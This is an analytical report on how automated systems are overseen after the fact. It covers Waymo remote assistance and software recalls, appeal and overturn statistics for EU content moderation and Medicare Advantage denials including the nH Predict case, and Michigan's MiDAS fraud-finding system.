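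Engineers and regulators review the driving after the fact by reading logs, crash reports and complaints, and they can change how every car in the fleet drives. Their work protects only people whom a fault has not already injured.

### One request for help

Waymo's letter to Senator Markey (2026) explains what happens when a Waymo car meets an ambiguous situation, such as a truck ahead that may be parked or only waiting to turn.

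The car sends a question to the remote staff, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed. Software assigns the question to a free agent certified for that type of request. The agent answers it or suggests a path around the obstacle. The car keeps making its own decisions while it waits, and it usually resolves the question before the agent replies.

If the agent suggests a path, the car checks it against what its sensors detect. In one of Waymo's videos, the car waits to take a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it. The agent then returns to a general pool to wait for the next request from any car. If the connection fails, the car looks for a place to pull over. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, gave Markey a similar account.

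Waymo also reviews its remote helpers' work after the fact. It logs each exchange, and team leads check a sample for correctness and speed. A helper who makes a mistake loses their certificate until they retrain.

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares remote help to phoning a friend and says that the car's software is in control at all times. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in driverless-car safety, disagrees. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he suggests that a car could count as Level 2 for the few tens of seconds when it is getting help. On that view, a safety assessment has to cover the car and the remote worker together.

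An incident in Austin, Texas, supports Koopman's argument. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No". The car then drove past the bus, and nobody was hurt.

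The software steered the car, but the agent's answer determined what the car did. Waymo says its cars can reject bad advice, which is probably a good safeguard against a suggested path that would hit a cyclist. The safeguard is much weaker when the car requests help identifying something, because it does so when its own identification is uncertain. Markey's office asks whether the agent lacked a US driving licence, since Waymo's overseas staff need only a local one. That probably doesn't explain an error made in Michigan.

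### Staffing, request rates and response times

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drove more than four million miles a week. That is one agent for every 43 cars, and about 340 miles driven per agent each hour. About half of the agents work in the Philippines. A senior team in the United States handles the most complex cases, collisions and contact with the police.

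Waymo gives its average response time only as "a matter of seconds", including the time the agent needs to think. The signal takes about 150 milliseconds one way to its American centres and about 250 to those abroad. The extra tenth of a second would be a serious risk if the agents were steering, but it adds little to a response that takes several seconds. Markey's office nonetheless treats the longer delay as a serious risk.

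Markey asked seven companies how often their cars need help, and all of them refused to say. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the raw number means little because the car resolves most requests itself. Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen, but because the figure is still secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the cars drive better or Waymo has set them to request help less often.

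### When the car detects no problem

Waymo's agents respond to requests from the cars rather than watching them for mistakes, so they receive no request when a car confidently misreads a situation.

The worst known case involved Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, after which the car was programmed to pull over. The car set off again with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 miles an hour. She survived with severe injuries.

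The car was moving to reach a minimal risk condition. The safety of that maneuver depends on how accurately the software models the car's surroundings, and Cruise's software was no longer tracking the woman. A person looking at the scene would have kept the car still, but the car moved without waiting for a person's approval.

A later Waymo crash was handled better. On 23 January 2026, a child ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California, and a Waymo car struck the child while braking from 17 miles an hour. The car stopped in its lane almost at once. The NTSB found that a remote agent called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. The child reported minor injuries.

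Waymo's school-bus fault, which began the previous autumn, also involved a confident mistake. Waymo had programmed its cars not to block buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting behind or opposite a stopped school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on, although the bus still had its stop arm out. Waymo explains this in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). (NHTSA is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of car safety.)

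The January failure in Austin was the opposite of the autumn's violations, because the car stopped correctly and requested help, but the agent made a mistake. Responding to the autumn's violations by making cars request help more often would have given agents more chances to make such mistakes.

### When many cars ask at once

It would also have needed more agents. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation first, and so many did so at once that a backlog formed and cars stood still in streets that were already jammed. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

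Suppose 70 agents each take 30 seconds to handle a request. Together they can answer 140 a minute, which is plenty if the fleet normally sends 50. But if 700 cars send a request in the same minute, the last one waits five minutes, and by then some of the first cars have reached another dark signal. A real queue could easily be longer, because not every agent is certified for every type of request.

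Staffing for the average fails here because the requests are not independent. A power cut, flood or earthquake causes the same problem for hundreds of cars at once, when the police and fire services most need clear roads. Waymo said afterwards that it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was smaller. It decided to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark signals more decisively. This shortens the queue but removes a human check, so the company has to be confident that the cars are right about the signals.

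### How one correction reaches the whole fleet

A recall of a driverless car rarely involves a garage. In American law a recall is a formal admission that a vehicle has a safety defect, together with a remedy. When the defect is in the software and the company owns all the cars, it can install the remedy remotely and file the paperwork later. The school-bus fault went like this:

| Date | Event |
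|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo produces the release that brings out the fault |
| Mid-September | Most of the fleet receives it |
| 22 September | First known violation |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides on an urgent software fix |
| 5–17 November | The fix reaches every affected car |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall for 3,067 vehicles |
| 9 November 2026 | NHTSA announces an inquiry into whether the fix worked |

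Eight weeks passed between the first known violation and the end of the update. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) puts the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week, so the cars covered about 16 million miles in that time. Waymo knows of 12 traffic citations for the fault. Like reversals on appeal, citations give only a minimum count of errors, because a car is cited only if someone records the violation.

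Waymo's engineers traced the fault after noticing that its cars were passing school buses with the stop arm out at a higher rate. This kind of alarm works well because it tracks one specific behaviour. The regulator learned of the problem from a media report about a car in Atlanta. In Austin, cameras on the school buses record any vehicle that passes a stop arm, which gave the school district evidence independent of Waymo and its cars.

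The update reached the whole fleet in 12 days, but the evidence that it worked is poor. On 24 November, an NHTSA official wrote to Waymo about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented, and asked whether the company would stop driving there at the start and end of the school day (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district said that five of the 19 had happened after the update. Waymo replied that the fix was sufficient and kept its cars on the road at those hours, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

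A year later, NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished the update. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the new inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. The timing of the incidents does not prove that the fix failed, because the period after the update was much longer than the two months before it, and at least one later violation began with a remote agent's wrong answer. Still, a fix that had fully worked should have left very few incidents.

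Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. By the rule of thumb for clean audits, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters with school buses without a violation to show that its cars fail less than once in 1,000 encounters.

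### Restricting where the cars may drive

A company that cannot fix a fault quickly can limit where and when its cars drive. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove into it. That same day, Waymo further restricted where and when its fleet could drive, to avoid a high risk of flooding on fast roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that the company was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the recall in May.

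The response took less than a day, but the recall covers software going back to March 2022, so the weakness may have been there for four years before a flood revealed it. A random audit of ordinary trips probably wouldn't have found it, because few of them include a flooded highway. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes the same difficulty across the 15 cities where the company now operates, as more cars encounter more situations they weren't prepared for.

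Companies can also lift restrictions too soon. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) records that Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June 2026 because they might enter closed construction zones on freeways. Waymo limited freeway driving in the meantime. By autumn its cars were back on California's freeways, and three of them drove into an active construction closure near Burlingame. The cars ran identical software, so one would expect them to make the same mistake in the same place.

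California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrective steps (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo pointed out that the Burlingame incident caused no collision or injury. It then stopped freeway trips in all its markets, its second such halt in California that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Later that month, Waymo issued two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. The recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

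### What companies have to report

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, they have five days to report a serious crash, such as one that kills someone, sends someone to hospital or involves a pedestrian. They report minor crashes monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Waymo told NHTSA about the Santa Monica crash on the day it happened and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026).

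The order covers only crashes, so an incident in which a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't have to be reported. This helps explain why the regulator first heard about the school-bus fault from the media. The gap matters because a near miss can reveal the same fault as a crash before anyone is hurt. California has narrowed it with a law that, from July 2026, lets police issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

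Reports also have to be complete. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA about the 2023 crash left out that the car had dragged a pedestrian. The California DMV suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond to collisions. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, and in a separate criminal case it admitted filing a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. Cruise had estimated that, without the fix, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. For a fleet driving four million miles a week, that is one crash every 2.5 to 25 weeks.

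### Crash rates compared with human drivers

The case for letting these cars drive without human approval rests mainly on their crash record. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and driverless cars remove the risk of a drunk or sleeping driver. Waymo reported in its letter to Markey that, over its fleet's first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers had in the same areas.

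The letter gives no confidence interval, but an earlier journal article by Kusano and colleagues, who work at Waymo, does. Over 56.7 million miles, they found 85 percent fewer such crashes than the human benchmark, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 39 to 99 percent. The interval is wide because serious crashes are rare, but even a 39 percent reduction would be a large improvement.

Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but it leaves the descriptions in its crash reports to NHTSA public, so outsiders can check many of the individual cases. The choice of comparison group matters more. The human benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. The earlier miles were mostly on city streets, so they provide little evidence about freeways, where Waymo had so much trouble in 2026.

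Deaths are too rare for these figures to support a firm conclusion. American drivers have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so 127 million miles of average driving would produce about 1.5. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the average driver would have a 22 percent chance of no deaths over that distance. A fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was below average. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation arrived at a similar figure, 275 million, in 2016.

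At the pace Waymo reported in February, its total should have passed 250 million miles by the autumn of 2026. But its cars have been involved in fatal crashes, including one in January 2025 in which a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo. Adding up miles driven on many versions of the software also assumes that the current version is at least as safe as the earlier ones, but the August 2025 release made the cars worse around school buses.

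Critics reply that a good average does not excuse a specific fault. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, stresses that the December recall did not fully solve the problem. Waymo's defenders could answer that human drivers are no better at stopping for school buses. Five of the six vehicles that passed the Austin bus on 12 January had human drivers, whose behavior a software update cannot correct. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall.

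The cars probably cause fewer serious injuries than human drivers, which is a good reason to allow them on the road. But it hardly justifies keeping them near school buses while a fix is unproven. Austin's schools had asked Waymo to stay away only when children were getting on and off the bus, so the company would have lost a few hours of business on school days.

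## Appeals in content moderation and health insurance

People whose posts disappear, or whose insurers refuse to pay for care, usually find out quickly and can appeal. The European Union and the United States require large companies to publish how often people appeal and how often they win. These figures don't show how often the original decisions were wrong or whether software made them, although commentators tend to quote overturn rates on appeal as error rates and to assume that the decisions were automated.

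### From an automatic removal to an outside ruling

Suppose a platform's software deletes a photograph because it detects nudity. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the platform must send the user a statement of reasons, which gives the grounds for the decision and details of any automation. A copy without personal data goes to a public database. The user can then file a free internal complaint, and the platform reviews its decision. If it stands by the removal, the user can go to an independent dispute body.

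Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* explains how the Centre handles users' disputes with platforms over content. The user fills in a short form, free of charge. Staff check that the dispute is eligible, request the content from the platform and judge whether the platform followed its own rules. From April 2025 to March 2026, a decision took 65 days on average. Platforms must engage in good faith but do not have to follow the ruling.

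In December 2025, a Czech photographer complained to the centre that Facebook had removed an artistic nude, although the picture was blurred as Facebook's owner, Meta, requires. The centre sided with the photographer, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026.

If the platform does not send the content within 30 days, the centre may rule for the user by default. The user then wins without anyone having examined the case, and the platform may still not act on the ruling.

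### What the European figures count

According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions in two years and platforms reversed 30 percent of them, or almost 50 million. That is a large benefit even if some reversals did not correct real mistakes.

An analyst's article, *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, adds up what the largest platforms reported for the second half of 2025. The platforms decided 45.3 million internal complaints and reversed their original decisions in 39.1 percent of them. Outside bodies decided 7,770 disputes, 85.5 percent of them against the platform. The totals are not official statistics, but their size is plausible given the Commission's figures, which work out to about 41 million appeals per half-year.

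The services in the total differ enormously:

| Service | Complaints, second half of 2025 | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Search | 17.8 million | Not reported |

The complaints range from sellers who want a product listing restored to people who posted an insult, and each service defines a complaint differently. The 39.1 percent also excludes Google Search, which did not report outcomes. The overall rate would be 28 percent if Google reversed none of those 17.8 million decisions and 56 percent if it reversed all of them.

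Appealed decisions are not typical of the rest, so the analyst is too generous in calling the reversal rate the closest thing to a self-graded error rate that the DSA offers. YouTube's reversal rate of 9.6 percent could mean that its decisions are good, that its users complain about anything, or that its second reviewers rarely change their minds. YouTube also issued 1.5 million of the 1.65 million suspensions that platforms imposed for repeated and "manifestly unfounded" complaints. Either it gets far more abuse of its complaint system than other platforms or it is quicker to call a complaint abusive.

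The 85.5 percent is even harder to read. The analyst suggests that stronger cases may survive to the outside stage, or that platforms may be too lenient with themselves at the internal one. Default rulings are probably a bigger factor. Appeals Centre Europe's decisions in the year to March 2026 break down like this:

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Default ruling against the platform | 7,378 | 72% |
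| Against the platform after reviewing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| For the platform after reviewing the content | 1,193 | 12% |

Platforms lost 88 percent of these disputes with the defaults included, close to the analyst's figure for all outside bodies. They lost 59 percent of the disputes in which staff saw the content.

Defaults could also explain why the platforms' record appeared to worsen sharply. The European Commission reported an outside overturn rate of 52 percent for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. Appeals Centre Europe began taking disputes about suspended accounts that June, and by the following March Meta had supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 such disputes. The centre overturned only 35 percent of the few suspensions it could review across all platforms.

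In over 70 percent of the decisions behind the 59 percent figure, someone wanted the platform to take a post down, so the figure mostly concerns refusals to remove posts rather than wrongful removals. The centre overturned 63 percent of those refusals, compared with 52 percent of removals. It can often open a link to a post that is still online, but needs the platform's help to see one that has been taken down.

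### Which decisions software made

The statements of reasons ought to show how many of these decisions were automated, but they often disagree with the same platforms' summary reports, which should describe the same activity. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) reports this after comparing the two sources, using 630 million statements from eight platforms in the second half of 2025.

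Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their summaries but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. Pinterest's summary showed very high levels of full automation, but its database entries overwhelmingly described content that people had detected and decisions that were partly automated. X marked nearly all its entries as involving no automation, although it had supposedly dealt with the content on the day the content appeared. TikTok marked 91 percent of its entries as fully automated.

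An outsider cannot reliably calculate an overturn rate for automated decisions alone from records like these, because the 165 million appeals challenge decisions made by software, by people and by both together, in unknown proportions.

The number of decisions is uncertain too. TikTok reported 259 million actions taken on its own initiative under its own rules, but the database holds only 169 million. It reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints, which is 2.8 percent of the first number and 4.2 percent of the second. If these reversals were used as a minimum count of wrongful actions, TikTok would meet a hypothetical target of under 3 percent based on its own report but miss it based on the database. Some of the reversals may also concern earlier decisions, or posts that TikTok had left up.

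Trujillo and colleagues cannot tell which record is right. They suspect that the two sets of data differ because different teams at X prepare them.

Platforms also publish accuracy figures for their software. Facebook reported a precision of 96 percent and a recall of 52 percent, meaning that 96 percent of the content its software flags breaks the rules, but the software finds only about half of the content that does. Appeals against removals cannot reveal the violations that the software misses.

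### Denials in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the American public health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over, and Medicare Advantage is the version that private insurers run. Almost all Medicare Advantage members need prior authorization for some services, such as chemotherapy or a stay in a nursing facility. The doctor requests the service, and the insurer decides whether to cover it. "Prior" means before the service is provided, and doesn't imply that a person checks a machine's decision before it takes effect. A refusal takes effect as soon as the insurer issues it, so an appeal is review after the fact.

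*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health-policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers denied 4.1 million of 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024, or 7.7 percent, in full or in part. A partial denial might allow 10 of 14 therapy sessions. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of those appealed.

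Out of every 1,000 denials, people appealed 115, of which insurers reversed 93 and upheld 22. About 9 percent of all denials were therefore reversed, or about 380,000 in the year. Nobody appealed the other 885 in every 1,000, about 3.6 million, so the appeals figures don't show whether those denials were correct. If every appeal was decided correctly, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9 percent, if every unappealed denial was right, to 98 percent, if every unappealed denial was wrong.

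A random sample can narrow that range. According to APTA (2022), the physical therapists' association, the inspector general of the US health department had experts examine 250 prior-authorization denials from 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers. The experts judged 13 percent to be errors. With 250 cases, the true figure could easily be from 9 to 17 percent.

If the 13 percent rate also held for 2024, insurers wrongly denied about 530,000 requests. Even if all 380,000 reversals corrected such errors, about 150,000 wrong denials would have stood. These estimates are rough, because the sample is older than the appeals data and federal rules on the criteria insurers may use have since become clearer. But they show that applying the 80.7 percent overturn rate to every denial, which would give 3.3 million errors, would be misleading.

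### Why the 2025 figures look different

For 2025, insurers had to post a new set of figures on their websites. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12 percent of standard requests and reversed 67 percent of the denials that people appealed. The denial rate is higher and the reversal rate lower than in the 2024 figures. Insurers may have become much stricter in a single year, but the two sets of figures are not comparable enough to prove it.

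The 2024 data cover all insurers and include urgent requests. The 2025 averages cover only non-urgent requests to six large insurers, which have 69 percent of members. Insurers denied urgent requests a little less often, at 10 percent.

The larger problem is that insurers had to publish percentages but not the counts behind them, so KFF weighted each insurer by its membership. In 2024 UnitedHealth had 1.0 requests per member and denied 12.8 percent, while Elevance had 3.0 per member and denied 4.2 percent. If the two had equal membership, weighting by members would give an average denial rate of 8.5 percent, while dividing their total denials by their total requests would give about 6.4 percent.

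Weighting by membership also distorts the overturn rate on appeal, because it gives Kaiser's few appeals as much influence as the far larger number at another insurer of the same size. Kaiser members appealed only 1.6 percent of denials in 2024, and Kaiser's overturn rate was the lowest of the six insurers in 2025, at 40 percent.

Some of the change may still be real. UnitedHealth's denial rate went from 12.8 percent of all requests to 17 percent of standard ones, which a different mix of insurers cannot explain. But even a real rise need not mean stricter decisions, because some insurers exempt doctors whose requests they nearly always approve, leaving a larger share of doubtful requests in the count.

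### Algorithms and the nH Predict case

None of these figures separates denials by software from denials by people. Insurers use AI in reviewing requests, and the inspector general's 2022 sample included errors from both manual and computerised review. A bill in Congress would make Medicare Advantage plans report how many requests they approve or deny using such technology.

Most of the argument about algorithms concerns care after a hospital stay. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers requests for nursing facilities in June 2024. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) sets the inspector general's results beside those for two more intensive kinds of care. The last column below multiplies the two before it:

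| Care requested | Typical cost of a stay | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals won | Denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | $16,000 | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | $24,000 | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | $43,000 | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

The contractor naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, handled half of the nursing-facility requests. It denied 14 percent, compared with 11 percent when insurers reviewed requests themselves. Insurers reversed 97 percent of naviHealth's denials on appeal.

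NaviHealth also makes nH Predict, a tool that predicts how many days of care a patient will need by comparing them with about six million earlier patients. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and others sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth had used the tool to deny care in breach of its insurance contracts.

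The widely quoted claim that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate comes from this lawsuit. Wendell Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, explains that the figure is the alleged share of appealed denials that were overturned, and that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed, according to the complaint. Even if the allegation is true, it doesn't establish the error rate for the other 99.8 percent.

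Optum, the UnitedHealth division that speaks for naviHealth, denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. It told Becker's that the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that decisions are based on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan (Becker’s *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). But Potter, a critic of the industry, points to internal documents in which naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the predicted length. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. Under that kind of pressure, a tool's predictions could determine the outcome of most cases even if a person signed every denial.

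The court has not decided who is right. It dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract go ahead, because UnitedHealth's plan documents had promised decisions by "clinical services staff" and "physicians". The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) left the question of the tool's role in coverage decisions for later. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code, but it must hand over documents on how the tool works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and how the company's AI Review Board oversaw it.

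The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing suggests the tool may have contributed, but the contractor and the tool arrived together, so it doesn't show which caused the increase. Other evidence suggests that a company can deny many requests without this algorithm. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that naviHealth denied 68 percent of requests for inpatient rehabilitation and 73 percent for long-term care hospitals, more than insurers or other contractors did. UnitedHealth gave sworn evidence that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either kind of care, and the plaintiffs offered nothing to contradict it.

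A ruling on the main question is still far off. Magistrate Judge Elkins gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected members, and expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026)). In August 2026 the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026)).

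### Why so many appeals succeed

Patrick Connole reports that AHIP, the insurers' trade association, attributes high overturn rates to doctors' offices, which it says often leave information out of the first request and supply it on appeal. Such a reversal does not prove that the first reviewer made a mistake. If half of the 380,000 reversals in 2024 were of this kind, the minimum number of wrong denials would fall to 190,000.

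Missing paperwork surely accounts for some reversals, but it is not always the doctor's fault. In the 2022 sample, some denials were wrong because insurers had requested documents they did not need. Missing paperwork also does not obviously explain why 95 percent of appealed denials were reversed for nursing facilities and only 36 percent for long-term care hospitals. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 percent of its appealed nursing-facility denials. If information was missing every time, the company could have asked for it before refusing.

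Insurers may also reverse denials for tactical reasons. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and a loss can hurt the plan's public quality rating. Reversing the denial may be safer, especially when few people appeal. In two other insurance markets, which have no automatic outside review, insurers reversed 47 and 43 percent of appealed denials in 2025, compared with 67 percent in Medicare Advantage. The markets also differ in their patients and services, so the comparison is only weak support for a tactical motive.

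The remaining explanation is that the first decisions were poor. Insurers' denial rates for nursing facilities ranged from 0.4 to 23 percent, and differences between their patients are unlikely to explain the whole range. The inspector general concluded that some people had been refused care they needed, though Healthcare Dive reports that the investigators cautioned that their data cannot show whether denials were inappropriate. First decisions about nursing facilities still look poor, because an insurer that reverses 95 percent of contested refusals is either misjudging the cases or refusing them before it has the evidence.

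The appeals process works for most people who use it. But in 2024 it changed the result of only 9 in 100 denials, so it is a weak safeguard for people who don't appeal.

### Who appeals

The share of denials appealed varies by insurer, from 1.6 percent at Kaiser to 19.9 percent at CVS in 2024. The overall rate has risen from 7.5 percent in 2019. The published data do not show whether older, sicker or poorer patients appeal less. For care after hospital discharge, people appeal more often when the stay costs more. That may be because more is at stake, or because hospitals that treat expensive patients have staff who know how to appeal.

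A low appeal rate does not show how many of the unappealed denials were wrong. Low appeal rates sometimes accompany high success rates, possibly because only the strongest cases are appealed. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs, people appealed 1.5 percent of denials for certain medical equipment in 2022 and won 63.9 percent of those appeals. They appealed 19.6 percent of denials for non-emergency ambulance transport and won 26.3 percent of those appeals. But among the large Medicare Advantage insurers, Kaiser has both the lowest appeal rate and the lowest overturn rate.

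On social media, some of the most active complainants are organisations. Three civil society groups brought more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,900 disputes in which Appeals Centre Europe reviewed the content, and they won 68 percent of their cases. One of them, the Slovak group digiQ, won 84 percent, mostly in cases about Slovak-language hate speech that the platforms' filters had missed or that nobody had assessed.

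These groups choose their cases to expose patterns, so their overturn rate is useless as an estimate for the whole platform. Like a targeted audit, this selection helps them find faults that individuals would not trace. But as far as the centre knows, the platforms have acted on only a handful of its rulings in these cases.

### What delay costs

Insurers answered half of standard requests within about a day in 2025, but reversing a denial takes much longer. According to KFF, an initial denial delayed post-hospital care by five to six days on average. Many patients pay a daily charge for their hospital bed while they wait. If the insurer reverses the denial, it can pay for the nursing facility from then on, but it cannot make up for the rehabilitation a frail patient has missed.

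Content disputes take longer still. A photographer may be happy to get a picture back after three months, but a post about an election is of little use once the vote is over. Racist comments about footballers that the centre wanted removed after a Champions League match in March 2026 stayed visible on Instagram. Someone who earns a living from a suspended account can lose two months' income waiting for a ruling, and the account may stay closed if the ruling is made by default.

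## Case reports: three late corrections and one staged release

Appeal statistics cover millions of decisions but show little about how a fault began or why it lasted. Auditors, judges and public inquiries have reconstructed this for three automated systems that went badly wrong. One accused people in Michigan of benefit fraud, another billed Australians for welfare debts, and the third sent an American broker's orders to the stock market. Utah is now trying a more cautious approach with an AI system that renews prescriptions. Doctors approve its decisions before they take effect, and the plan is to move in stages to reviewing them afterward.

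### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The software compared the earnings claimants reported with those their employers reported, and it could treat a mismatch as fraud. Government Technology reports that the system ran without human backup until 7 August 2015 and decided cases dating back to 2007. A fraud finding meant repaying the benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount, so a person who had received $3,000 would owe $15,000.

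The people MiDAS accused could see very little of this. Northern Express describes a claimant named Martin whose part-time job paid her every two weeks. The agency wanted weekly figures, so she divided each payment in half, while her employer reported what she had earned each week. If she earned $300 one week and $100 the next, she would have reported $200 for each, and the software would have found a mismatch in both weeks even though the total was correct. MiDAS determined that she had committed fraud. It took her a year and a half to clear her name, and she learned the details of the accusation only at the end.

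Other people did not know they had been accused. In *Cahoo v. SAS*, a federal lawsuit, claimants alleged that MiDAS gave people ten days to answer a multiple-choice questionnaire, treated silence as proof of fraud, and sent many of the questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped checking after returning to work. The state auditor found in April 2016 that the agency had failed to give proper notice in 2014, which kept people from appealing in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

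The fault should have been obvious within weeks. MiDAS decided more fraud cases in two years than the agency had handled in either of the previous two decades, so an alarm on the number of findings would have gone off early. If 85 percent of findings are wrong, even an audit of three chosen at random has a 99.7 percent chance of including at least one error.

Open Minds also reports that the auditor found fraud upheld in only 8 percent of appeals, which is further evidence of a high error rate. The overturn rate on appeal is normally a poor guide to the overall error rate, but when nearly every decision is wrong, the two must be close.

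The agency had little reason to look for errors. The state had introduced MiDAS partly to raise revenue, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), and each fraud finding brought in a penalty. The contractor that built the system maintained that it was working as the state intended. The agency stopped the fully automated findings in August 2015 but did not review most of the old ones until 2016 and 2017.

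### What the 93 percent measures

Accounts of MiDAS nearly always quote an error rate of 93 percent. Michigan Building Trades (2017) gives the counts behind it. The state had reviewed 22,427 of the 53,633 cases the system flagged as fraud, and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93 percent of those reviewed.

Those 22,427 were not a random sample of the 53,633. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) said it started with cases the computer had decided alone, then turned to roughly 28,000 in which staff had played some part. The headline of Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) was therefore too broad in applying the 93 percent to the state's unemployment fraud findings in general.

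The agency announced in August 2017 that it had finished, in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Robert Charette gave the final results in *IEEE Spectrum* the following January, and they include many more fully automated cases than the first review did:

| Findings reviewed | Number | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated, first review | 22,427 | 93% |
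| Some staff involvement, by May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Fully automated, final count | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some staff involvement, final count | 22,589 | 44% |

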